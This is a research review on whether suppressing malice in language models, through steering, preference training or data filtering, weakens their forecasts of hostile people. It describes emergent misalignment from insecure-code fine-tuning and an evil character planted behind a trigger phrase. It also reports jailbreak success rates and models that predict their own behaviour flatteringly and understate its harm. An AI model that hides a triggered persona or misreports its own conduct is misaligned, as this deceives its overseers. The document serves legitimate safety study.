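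In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked more generally whether different personas use the same representation of their preferences. They had Gemma-3-27B, an aligned model from Google, choose between pairs of tasks to estimate how strongly the default assistant favoured each task. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict these preferences. They paired each of 500 harmful tasks with a benign one on the same topic and compared the probe's scores on conversations in which the model complied. They repeated this comparison after instructing the model to adopt an evil persona.

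Since the evil prompt changes the text of the conversation, the probe might have detected the wording rather than preferences. As a control, the researchers trained a second probe on a text encoder, a model that turns a passage into a list of numbers representing its content. The table gives the average score for harmful tasks minus the score for benign ones.

| Probe reads | As the assistant | As the evil persona |
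|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, Gemma's probe scored harmful tasks above benign ones, but the text encoder's probe still scored them below. The encoder could have registered a reversal, because an instruction to lie flipped its scores for true and false statements in another test. This makes it likely that Gemma's probe found a representation of something like "what the current character wants", and that the evil persona uses the same representation.

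The probe also predicted the evil persona's preferences across tasks with a correlation of 0.24. The evil persona's preferences correlate at −0.15 with the assistant's, so a probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should have done worse than chance. But a correlation of 0.24 explains only about 6% of the variation. Gilg and colleagues also found that probes were biased towards the persona they were trained on, so the personas seem to share only part of the machinery.

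This resembles the simulation theorists' view, in which the same decision-making system can work from another person's desires. It also suggests that erasing the preference direction would be a poor way to remove malice. Steering along it made the evil persona more evil but had no measurable effect on how evil the assistant was. Erasing it might weaken the model's representation of anyone's preferences, kind or cruel. However, the experiment concerned characters the model was playing, and a model might predict an opponent's preferences in some other way.

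### What suppressing a trait costs

Developers can counter a trait such as evil by subtracting its persona vector every time the model runs, or by preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Preventative steering is meant to work because, if the training data would push the model towards evil, the vector already supplies it, so training builds less of it into the model's weights. Most of the trait should then disappear when the developer removes the vector.

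If the model uses the same direction for its own malice and for predicting other people's, preventative steering should be the safer choice. Subtraction interferes with that direction whenever the assistant makes a forecast, while preventative steering doesn't intervene on the activations after training. Training might still teach the weights to counteract the added vector, and that effect would remain after the vector is removed. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on forecasts of malicious people, so the available figures cover other side effects.

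Subtracting a trait vector generally causes more side effects as its effect on the trait grows. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined eleven kinds of side effect in two Gemma-2 models and found that the total generally grew with the effect on the target. No method of steering activations had a consistently better trade-off between the two than prompting the model. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted vectors for sycophancy and hallucination from three aligned models, which brought both traits below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89%, except in a Llama model where subtracting the hallucination vector most strongly cut it to 40%.

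Chen and Arditi recommend preventative steering because it preserves accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025), they applied it while training on harmless data and found almost no change in MMLU accuracy. But the score for evil was already close to zero before they steered, so the method had hardly any malice to prevent.

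*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, tested harder cases. The training data in each of its nine setups showed one wanted trait, such as answering in French, and one unwanted trait, such as hate speech or emergent misalignment. Methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly often kept less of the wanted one. Preventative steering was among the better existing methods. The paper's own method replaces the steering vector with a small set of extra weights trained on the unwanted trait. One version suppressed that trait more while keeping about as much of the wanted one, but the averages were too uncertain to show how large the improvement was. No setup tested whether a model kept its understanding of hostile people, which is much more closely related to malice than speaking French is.

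Goyal and Daumé point out in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that researchers seldom check whether steering damages behaviours related to the target. Tang and colleagues found a large side effect of this kind. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 percentage points across the strengths of preventative steering they tried, but steering against hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4% in one Qwen model and from 61% to 22% in the Llama model. Hallucination stayed at 70% or higher in all three models. Part of the drop in successful harmful requests probably came from restoring refusals that fine-tuning on hallucinated answers had eroded.

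Refusing more harmful requests is usually good, but a model that does so could also withhold answers to legitimate questions about attackers, and its MMLU score would not reveal this.

A developer could also strengthen the model's assistant persona instead of weakening its villain persona. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes latents for helpful assistant personas that became less active after training on bad advice and that causally support aligned behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. So little training seems more likely to have changed the model's default persona than to have erased its knowledge of villains, though the researchers measured only its behaviour.

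### When harmful training damages the modelling of characters

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found signs that malicious models are worse at modelling people. If understanding malice required having it, one might expect them to be better, or at least no worse. The study fine-tuned four models on insecure code, which made them misaligned, and fine-tuned separate copies on secure code for comparison. Each model then answered 30 questions about moral values, ten times each, in the role of 100 different people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora.

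The models trained on insecure code gave more extreme answers. GPT-4o chose the top or bottom of the scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Consistency, measured as the inverse of the spread between repeated answers, fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code. Much of the instability therefore came from fine-tuning itself rather than from malice.

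None of these models showed a detectable drop on MMLU, so they had not simply lost general ability. In one of them, a Qwen3 model, Costa and Vicente also measured how many independent directions the activations for 1,000 personas spread across. At the last layer, this number was 10.5% lower after fine-tuning on insecure code than before. The misaligned model seems to have represented different personas more uniformly, at least near its output.

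Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, got a more reassuring result when they trained models directly on the answers of an evil character. The models became much more malicious, but their MMLU scores barely changed. The two results are compatible, because a model can do well on a knowledge test and still play a tour guide badly. Su and colleagues also showed that one set of weights can hold both a malicious character and an ordinary assistant. They trained models on mixed data so that the evil character appeared when a prompt contained a trigger phrase and stayed largely dormant otherwise.

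Neither study shows what happens when a developer removes malice. Costa and Vicente measured extremeness and consistency rather than accuracy about real people, and their personas weren't adversaries. Their secure-code results still matter for developers who want to fine-tune a model towards kindness, because even harmless training can make a model's portrayals of people less stable, and the usual knowledge tests may miss it.

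### Playing the attacker and predicting him

The head of security could tell the assistant to imagine being the administrator and ask what it does next, or she could ask it what the administrator will do. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) treats answering as a persona and answering about one as different prompt formats that may lead to different portrayals. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) compares first-person and third-person role-play of villains. The choice matters because a model may be able to describe a character it doesn't fully act out.

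In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this gap. They stopped 40 stories partway through and had each of six models play the characters from that point on. At intervals they interviewed the characters about their knowledge, relationships and values. The answers matched the original characters closely, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100, but the plots diverged from the originals. Only 7 of 240 runs ended with a character achieving a goal, and the most common ending was a standstill in which everyone kept their goals, avoided irreversible acts and waited.

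To find out why, Zhang and colleagues took 3,846 decisions and checked what the model did in the same situation without the character's personality. In about three-quarters of cases, its default action was one the character would also have accepted. In about one-sixth, the model held back by default where the character would have pushed harder. Characters who scored better in interviews did not have more influence over the model's choices.

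When a personality called for force, theft, deception or something similar, five of the six models still had the character go through with it about four times in five. The remaining fifth is a serious gap in a forecast of sabotage. An assistant playing the administrator might explain his resentment perfectly but have him wait rather than act, and the head of security would then underestimate the risk.

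Asking in the third person avoids some of this but can introduce another bias. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compared models' answers to "Imagine you are a person who..." and "Consider a person who...". The relations between emotions stayed largely the same, which suggests that both kinds of answer draw on shared knowledge. But in the third person, the models rated distressing situations as less unpleasant and less unfair. This bias could matter a good deal in the administrator's case, because his sense of unfair treatment is the main reason to expect revenge.

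It would probably be worse to ask the assistant what it would do in his place. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had models predict their own behaviour in nine tests. The predictions were no more accurate than the models' answers about capable AI agents in general, but they were more flattering and understated harmful behaviour. The head of security needs a forecast about a man who may want to do damage, but if she asks the assistant about itself, it will probably describe a decent assistant, just as she would hear about decent people if she asked about herself and her colleagues.

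## How preference training changes predictions of hostile behaviour

Nearly every assistant has gone through preference training, so its effect on forecasts is easier to study than that of other ways of removing malice. The graders whose choices guide the training tend to prefer polite, fair and cooperative responses. If the training also leads the assistant to expect more of this behaviour from other people, it will underestimate how likely the vengeful administrator is to act with hostility, even though no developer intended this.

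### The reward tilt

Preference training usually has two aims. The model should earn a high reward, which is a score that stands in for the graders' preferences, and it should stay close to the model it started as. The best trade-off between them is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Real training only approximates this ideal.

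Suppose that a base model is playing a repeated game and its partner has just cheated. It retaliates with a probability of 0.30 and cooperates with a probability of 0.70. Retaliation earns a reward of −1, cooperation earns 0, and β is 0.5. Retaliation's weight falls to 0.30 × exp(−2), or about 0.041, while cooperation keeps its 0.70. The new probability of retaliation is

0.041 / (0.041 + 0.70) = 0.055

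The developer presumably wanted this change in the model's own conduct. But if the model also assigns a probability of 0.055 to retaliation when it forecasts what a cheated person will do, and people retaliate 30% of the time, the forecast is too low by a factor of more than five.

The tilt divides the odds of retaliation by about 7.4, whatever they were before. A forecast of 90% therefore falls only to 55%, so strong evidence still affects the prediction. The effect resembles a lower but nonzero prior on hostile acts, so repeated attacks would eventually correct it.

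Preference training can bias forecasts against hostile behaviour directly, because graders may mark down a forecast like "he will probably destroy your backups" for sounding uncharitable and prefer "he will probably move on" because it sounds balanced. It could also have this effect if the training data contained no forecasts. A language model uses the same weights to generate its own actions and other people's, and the work on persona directions suggests that some of the internal processing is shared too. Training that makes the assistant less likely to retaliate may therefore make it less likely to predict that anyone else in the same position would.

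### Base and aligned models as predictors of people

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) provides the most relevant measurements. It covers 120 pairs of open-weight models, each with a base model and an aligned model from the same provider, and compares how well the two predicted 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games.

In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which may lose value with each round. In the persuasion game, a seller who profits from every sale recommends products to a buyer 20 times. In the negotiation game, two players haggle over a price. The remaining decisions come from ten-round versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if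 both do. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

Each model received the rules, the participant's role and the history so far. The researchers read the probabilities it gave to the possible decision words, such as "accept" and "reject", and rescaled them to add up to one. The model in each pair that correlated better with the human decisions won the comparison. The researchers left out pairs in which both models correlated below 0.3 with those decisions. They also left out pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on the decision words, so refusals can't explain the result.

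| Decisions | Base model wins | Aligned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| First round of bargaining | 32 | 61 |
| First round of persuasion | 23 | 30 |
| First round of negotiation | 33 | 39 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in the four multi-round families. They also won about five times as often as aligned models whether both received the same plain text or both received the aligned model's chat format, so formatting doesn't explain the lead.

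The head of security may not be able to fix the problem by asking explicitly for a forecast or telling the assistant to think like someone selfish. Shapira and colleagues tested both approaches in bargaining and negotiation. Base models outperformed preference-trained models in 105 of 108 comparisons when the prompt asked what a participant had decided, and in 100 of 106 when it described a person out to maximise personal gain. Casting the model as an outside observer didn't close the gap either.

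The differences were larger in bargaining than in the repeated matrix games, where people have the clearest opportunity to answer one betrayal with another. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation with human decisions was 0.22 for models with under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. In the matrix games, it grew only from 0.04 to 0.11. The base models weren't very good predictors either. Their correlations in the multi-round games rarely exceeded 0.5, so they rarely explained more than a quarter of the variation in human decisions.

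Shapira and colleagues think alignment shifts a model's predictions from how people behave towards how they ought to behave. This would make predictions more accurate for lotteries and simple one-shot games, but less accurate once players respond to what others have done to them. In the one-shot games, aligned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Human choices correlated with that equilibrium at 0.62.

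Some of the reversals are better supported than others. Of the three first-round leads, only the one in bargaining is statistically significant. The 57 wins in one-shot games need rechecking, because the paper's appendix lists correlations below 0.2 for every model on those games, and no pair with those correlations would have passed the 0.3 filter. The lottery reversal is more credible because its correlations are much higher, often between 0.5 and 0.8.

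Play in these games also differs from malevolence. Players bluff and retaliate, but one who rejects an offer may just be bargaining well. The human participants played against language models. Some knew this was possible, and a player who suspects that the opponent is a program has less reason to want revenge on it. Finally, the aligned models had gone through general assistant training, which typically combines preference training with imitation of good answers. Removing only spite might affect forecasts less, because the change is narrower, or more, because it acts directly on the motive.

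### Predictions that are too rational or too kind

"How people ought to behave" can mean what best serves their own interests or what other people would approve of. A system that expects either kind of behaviour will fail to predict that the administrator deletes the backups. If it expects self-interest, it will predict that he copies the customer list, and if it expects approved behaviour, it will predict that he hands in his laptop and looks for another job.

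Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, found the first error in models that included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The models predicted which of two gambles people would choose in 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with choosing the gamble with the higher expected value. People's choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. Reasoning raised the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices from 0.48 to 0.61, but it also made the predicted choices far too rational.

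A predictor like this would be poor at explaining why someone accepts a loss to hurt an enemy, and would tend to attribute the act to a hidden gain. People might not notice the mistake. In a second task, GPT-4o inferred people's preferences from their choices, and its inferences correlated at 0.97 with those that people drew, because people also treat others as more rational than they are. The head of security may therefore find a wrong explanation of the administrator convincing.

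Liu and colleagues didn't compare these models with their base versions, so preference training may not be the cause. They suggest that training on text edited to remove mistakes and fallacies could also lead models to overestimate how well people make decisions.

Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025), in *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models’ ability to predict*, tested chatbots' predictions of how people trade off their own interests against other people's. GPT-4 and GPT-4o correctly identified self-interested people, people who dislike inequality and altruists, but they underestimated self-interest and overestimated altruism, an error Capraro and colleagues call an "optimistic bias". None of the three groups is spiteful, so the study shows only that the models expected too much kindness from ordinary people.

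Models' own behaviour often differs from people's in the same directions. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews 15 comparisons and finds that models usually play more fairly, more cooperatively or closer to equilibrium than people do. In one of these studies, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), people contributed less and less to a common pot as the game went on, while models' contributions stayed flat or rose.

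Approved behaviour can still be harsh, though. *Outraged AI* compared 4,068 model agents with 1,159 adults in a game where an observer can pay to punish unfairness. The models' punishment was almost all-or-none, and they gave less weight to the cost than people did. If that pattern carries over to forecasts, an assistant could overestimate revenge that looks like justice and underestimate cruelty that has no excuse. Its forecast for the administrator might then depend on whether the head of security mentions that the administrator's manager treated him badly.

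### Whether the knowledge survives

Shapira and colleagues interpret their results as showing that alignment lowers the probability models assign to some human behaviour, rather than removing their knowledge of it. They argue that a loss of knowledge would have made aligned models worse everywhere, but these models did better on lotteries and one-shot games. This rules out general damage, but not a narrower loss in which a model keeps its textbook game theory and loses knowledge of how grudges build up over several rounds.

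In bargaining, the correlation between the model's predictions and human choices went from 0.35 for the base version of Llama-3-70B to −0.36 for the aligned version, which tended to give acceptance a higher probability in the cases where people rejected the offer. The simplest version of the tilt, in which training divides the odds of every hostile act by 7.4, doesn't fit this result either. The aligned model would still rank situations in the same order as the base model, so the correlation might weaken but would be unlikely to change sign.

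The formula allows for this if rewards depend on the situation, for example if graders like a firm response to one offer and dislike it for another. But then the head of security couldn't correct the forecasts by raising every estimate of hostility by the same factor. She would need to know in which situations the training had distorted them.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models keep their knowledge after post-training. The researchers gave three pairs of base and post-trained models 59 questions from a survey of Americans' economic opinions. In one test, the models answered repeatedly as members of a group, and the researchers added up the answers. In the other, the models estimated what share of the group would choose each option.

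For the largest pair, with 32 billion parameters, the error on role-played answers was 0.44 for the base model and 0.64 for the post-trained one, worse than the 0.58 from spreading answers evenly. On direct estimates, the post-trained model's error was lower, at 0.35 against the base model's 0.46. The middle-sized pair showed the same pattern, but post-training made almost no difference to the smallest pair's direct estimates. The larger post-trained models evidently still had information about people's opinions that didn't show in their role-play.

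Liu and colleagues also found that when they asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead of people, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what people had actually chosen. So the model could represent a less rational chooser, but didn't do so when predicting people.

These results suggest that the head of security could instead ask how many of 100 administrators, dismissed in these circumstances with their access still open, would destroy something. The forecasting prompt that failed in Shapira's experiment, by contrast, was about one participant's decision, and the forecast came from the probability of the next word. But the results may not carry over to sabotage, because opinions about the economy are much less sensitive than revenge, and graders may have discouraged high estimates of sabotage as well as vivid portrayals of it.

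### Broader tests and models that reason first

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata et al., 2026) tested the general claim on a much larger scale. It used Psych-201, a dataset of nearly 26 million responses by 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. On average, post-trained models gave people's actual responses lower probabilities than base models did. The effects were small (d = 0.11 for instruction tuning), but they have grown in newer models. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the effect rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving. Describing the individual participant, including age and clinical diagnosis where available, made almost no difference.

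Binz and colleagues' results also suggest that approval is only part of the explanation. Training models to process images reduced their fit to human behaviour too (d = 0.07), and there is no obvious reason this would bias them against retaliation. Some of the loss may come from further training of any kind. Similarly, Costa and Vicente found that fine-tuning on harmless code made portrayals of people less stable.

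The loss appeared in every domain, including risky choices, whereas Shapira and colleagues found that alignment helped with lotteries. The studies used different measures, and Binz and colleagues' score penalises overconfidence, which a correlation doesn't. However, post-trained models picked the human response less often, so overconfidence can't explain the whole loss.

In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found that, across 20 datasets, instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them where people are divided. They attribute this to tuned models following the task better but spreading their answers too narrowly. This trade-off may matter more for rare hostile acts. If most dismissed employees do nothing, a narrow forecast will look accurate on average while missing the few who come back to do harm.

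No published study appears to repeat Shapira's comparison on frontier models that reason before answering. Outsiders would struggle to do so, because developers don't release those models' base versions. Binz and colleagues included models trained to reason and found a slightly larger loss (d = 0.14), but they scored the probability of each response without letting the models reason first.

Reasoning could help by giving a model room to consider revenge before it settles on an answer. The indirect evidence is not very encouraging:

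- *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that thinking models make more rational choices of their own than non-thinking models, across families and sizes.
- In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), people strayed further from textbook play as games became more complex, while a reasoning model, GPT-OSS, stayed close to it.
- On tests of inferring what others think, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models did better on one benchmark and worse on another.
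- *OmniSimulator* (2026) found that turning on thinking in Qwen3 models gave little or no consistent gain in simulating users. The models often wrote generic justifications instead of working out the person's state of mind.

In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bini and colleagues (2026) tested models on economic and financial questions. Larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but advanced models were often more rational than people in tasks about beliefs. Spite is a preference, so newer models might represent it better, but the experiments measured the models' own answers rather than their forecasts of an opponent.

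Further training can also improve predictions when that is its purpose. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices, predicted people better than its base model did, even on experiments outside its training data (d = 0.28). In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to simulate people, and the models' reactions came close to those of real users, whereas helpfulness training had made simulated people too agreeable. For the administrator's case, the training data would have to include people who set out to do harm. Psych-201 consists largely of learning tasks, gambles and language tests, so a model trained on it could learn how inconsistent people are without learning much about revenge.

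## Filtering hostile material out of the training data

Filtering changes the text a model learns from, while preference training works on a model that has already learned about revenge. If the model never sees accounts of dismissed employees taking revenge, the head of security may gain nothing by asking how many of 100 dismissed administrators would destroy something, because the model has no suppressed answer to reveal. Filtering therefore carries a greater risk of missing knowledge than the other methods do. Preference training and steering mostly change how a model uses what it knows, and even unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the material.

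A filter usually uses a classifier to score text for some unwanted property, and the developer discards text that scores above a threshold. In document-level filtering, the developer discards the whole document, even if it is a long court report about a sabotage case that quotes one threatening email. In token-level filtering, the developer targets only the email, either replacing it with a placeholder or leaving it in the text without training the model to predict it.

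The effect of filtering depends as much on what the classifier targets as on how finely it filters. A classifier for threats and insults would remove a former employee's rant about his manager but keep a calm incident report on how he deleted the backups. The model would then learn what such people do, but less about how they think. The available measurements cover the filtering of toxic language, medical knowledge and hacking material, so they are at best analogies for filtering malevolence.

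### The cost of removing toxic text

A filter that makes a model less abusive can also make it worse at recognising abuse. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues measured both effects in models with 1.5 billion parameters. They used a classifier for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups to score the documents in C4, a large collection of web pages, from 0 to 1. They then trained models only on documents that scored below a given threshold. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

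| Filter | Documents kept | Toxicity of the model's own text | Identifying toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the least toxic documents | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |

At the strictest threshold, the model's own toxicity fell ten times as much as its ability to identify toxicity. The 5.2% loss in that ability is an average over four tests, and it was very uneven. The score fell from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen, a standard set of toxic and harmless statements, but from 84.2 to 75.6 on the hardest of the adversarial sets. People who attack a company also try to avoid detection, so the adversarial result is probably the better guide for a security system.

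The models were fine-tuned on labelled examples of toxic text before these tests, yet the filtered models still did worse. This suggests that they lacked knowledge, since fine-tuning should have easily corrected a model that merely underestimated toxicity or had the knowledge but did not express it.

Some of the decline could be due to having less training text, because the strictest filter discarded 39% of the documents. Scores on question-answering tests, most of which have nothing to do with toxicity, also fell by an average of 2.7%. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because when Longpre and colleagues filtered C4 for writing quality, the models got better at identifying toxic text even though the filter removed more than half of the documents.

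Toxicity filters are also likely to remove fiction. In the Pile, a second collection that mixes web pages with books, code and academic papers, the books contained the most toxic language, although they also scored well for quality. Removing only the books, about 7% of the data, reduced performance on toxicity identification by 1.3%, compared with 1.0% for a toxicity filter that removed 9% of the Pile. Novels are presumably one of the main sources from which a model can learn how a grudge develops from the first humiliation to revenge, so developers who want to preserve a model's understanding of adversaries should be wary of filters that discard books for strong language.

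### Adding toxic text on purpose

Developers rarely use a base model straight out of pretraining, so what matters is how much toxicity remains after they try to remove it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether toxicity is easier to remove from a model trained on more toxic text. They drew on earlier evidence suggesting that alignment training tends to bypass the mechanisms that produce toxic text rather than remove them. They reasoned that if the model will keep its knowledge of toxicity anyway, it may be better for the model to represent that knowledge well.

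They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of text from C4. They then varied how much text they added from 4chan, an anonymous forum with much abusive content, so that it made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total. Every model saw the same clean text, so a lack of it can't explain any difference between them.

Toxicity detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan posts rose. General knowledge barely changed. After equal amounts of training, MMLU accuracy was 31.2% for the model trained with no toxic data and 32.8% for the model trained with 20% toxic data.

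The models trained on toxic data also represented toxicity more clearly internally. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, to distinguish toxic statements from harmless ones. The average probe was only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% toxic data than in the clean one. But the toxic-data model had more heads with unusually high accuracy. These heads matter for steering because a developer can intervene on a few of them and leave the rest unchanged.

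The researchers then steered 30 heads away from toxicity at three strengths. The next table shows the toxicity of the models' continuations of ToxiGen prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures in brackets are the models' loss on ordinary web text, where a higher loss means worse prediction.

| Steering | Clean data only | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Weak | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
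| Medium | 28.3 (2.72) | 8.2 (2.85) |
| Strong | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |

Without steering, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, and it predicted ordinary text much better. The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, where the strongly steered clean model was less toxic (13.3 against 20.1) but had a higher loss. Beyond 10% toxic data, toxicity after steering began to rise again but stayed below the clean model's.

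Preference training showed a similar pattern. After it, the clean model had a toxicity score of 38.9 on ToxiGen, and the model trained with 10% toxic data had a score of 27.5. The gap was much smaller after ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, with scores of 39.3 and 37.6. Toxic data also gave some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts built to break a model's safeguards. Under strong steering, these attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% of the time on the model trained with toxic data. Without steering, they succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models.

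If malevolence works the same way, a strict filter could leave the model with less information about hostile people and also make any malice it still learns harder to remove without side effects.

### Why a rare concept gets tangled up with others

Li and colleagues explain their result with a measure they call entanglement. For a concept i with direction v_i, of length 1, it is

entanglement of i = the largest |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

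This is the absolute cosine similarity between the concept and its closest neighbour. The sign doesn't matter because erasing a direction disturbs a concept that points the opposite way as much as one that points the same way.

A model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles. Suppose a model has two dimensions for three concepts. If it spreads them evenly, every pair has an absolute similarity of 0.5. But suppose two of the concepts are common and the third is rare. Training reduces the average error, and confusion involving the rare concept seldom adds to it. The model can therefore do well by putting the common concepts at right angles to each other and the rare one between them, at 45 degrees to both. The rare concept's entanglement is then 0.71. If a developer erases the rare concept, each common concept loses half its signal (0.71 × 0.71),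 compared with a quarter in the even arrangement.

Li and colleagues tested the idea by training a tiny four-dimensional transformer to learn twelve repeating sequences. If the sequences were arranged as evenly as possible, the entanglement would be about 0.43. The researchers made four of the sequences rare and trained the network ten times for each degree of rarity. The rare sequences were more entangled than the others, and the difference shrank with more examples of the rare sequences.

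They measured entanglement only in this toy network. In the Olmo models, the better probes and cleaner steering fit the explanation but don't establish it. If the explanation is right, a model that has seldom encountered vengefulness might represent it with directions that mostly represent something else, such as anger or firmness. Steering against vengefulness could then make an assistant worse at understanding angry customers or less willing to refuse their requests.

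Li and colleagues' models were very small by current standards. They were trained on at most 26 billion tokens and scored only six to eight points above guessing on MMLU. The problem may be milder in frontier models, which have many more dimensions and are trained on so much text that a concept can make up a tiny share of it and still appear millions of times.

Toxicity is also a poor proxy for spite. The administrator may never have written anything ruder than a curt resignation letter, which a toxicity classifier would not flag. Detecting an insult is also much easier than predicting what the person who wrote it will do next. These experiments support the claim that filtering can remove knowledge of hostile language, but they give only indirect evidence about knowledge of hostile motives.

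### Removing a whole subject

Rathi and Radford (2026) make the best case for filtering in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models while preserving related subjects such as biology. Medical knowledge stood in for dangerous knowledge that small models can't yet show. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared document filtering with token filtering.

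Token filtering removed less knowledge of biology than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge. It also became more effective as the models grew. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable decline on subjects outside biology and medicine.

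Effective filtering is a problem for a developer who wants the model to keep the knowledge, because it prevents the model from learning the subject and the loss is hard to reverse. The largest model needed about 13 times as much fine-tuning text to regain normal medical performance after the strictest form of token filtering as it did after a leading unlearning method.

Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn to refuse medical questions even if it knows little about medicine. Linear probes distinguished medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap closed as the models grew. The researchers also trained the models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably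 more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

This appears to conflict with the toxicity studies, in which filtered models were worse at recognising what the filter had removed. Rathi and Radford think the tasks differ. A model that has never learned medical vocabulary can recognise a medical question because the words are unfamiliar. Toxic text mostly uses words the model has seen in harmless contexts, so the model can't recognise it that way. They tested this explanation by checking whether probes could separate neurology text from infectious disease text. The filtered models struggled, even though they could identify both as medical.

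Malevolence looks much more like toxicity than like medicine. Every word in "he logged in on Saturday and deleted the backups" is ordinary, and only the man's motive makes the deletion revenge. Even if a filtered model learned to recognise questions about sabotage, it might not distinguish revenge from extortion, just as the medical models could not distinguish one specialty from another. It could reliably refuse the head of security's question and still be unable to answer it if she got around the refusal.

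Rathi and Radford suggest that their results probably extend to filters for undesirable character traits. Their explanation of the toxicity results gives some reason to doubt this, because a trait has no distinctive vocabulary for a filter to remove.

A malevolence filter may be less destructive than feared, because models can learn from fragments that a filter misses. OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short quotations in English documents, even though its training data was supposed to be in English. Motives such as revenge appear in news reports, history, scripture and children's stories, often in a single sentence. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in the classifier's error rate made filtering considerably less effective. A developer could compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold, but that would also remove more unrelated text. Filtering is therefore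 better suited to broad subjects than to narrow dispositions. A filter strict enough to erase a model's understanding of revenge would probably do obvious damage elsewhere first, while a moderate one might weaken that understanding in ways that are harder to notice.

Rathi and Radford propose handling knowledge that is useful to both attackers and defenders by giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a full one. The developer wouldn't have to train the full model from scratch, because most of the filter's effect comes early in training and the missing material can be added back with fairly little extra training. A security team could then use the full model if the developer had removed malevolence from it by some other means.

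### Rewriting hostile text instead of deleting it

Developers can also keep the facts in a harmful passage and change how it presents them. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages, keeping the useful information but explaining why the behaviour was dangerous or wrong. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In one version of the experiment, they also inserted a special tag into harmful text so that the model being trained would learn to predict the tag when harmful text was coming.

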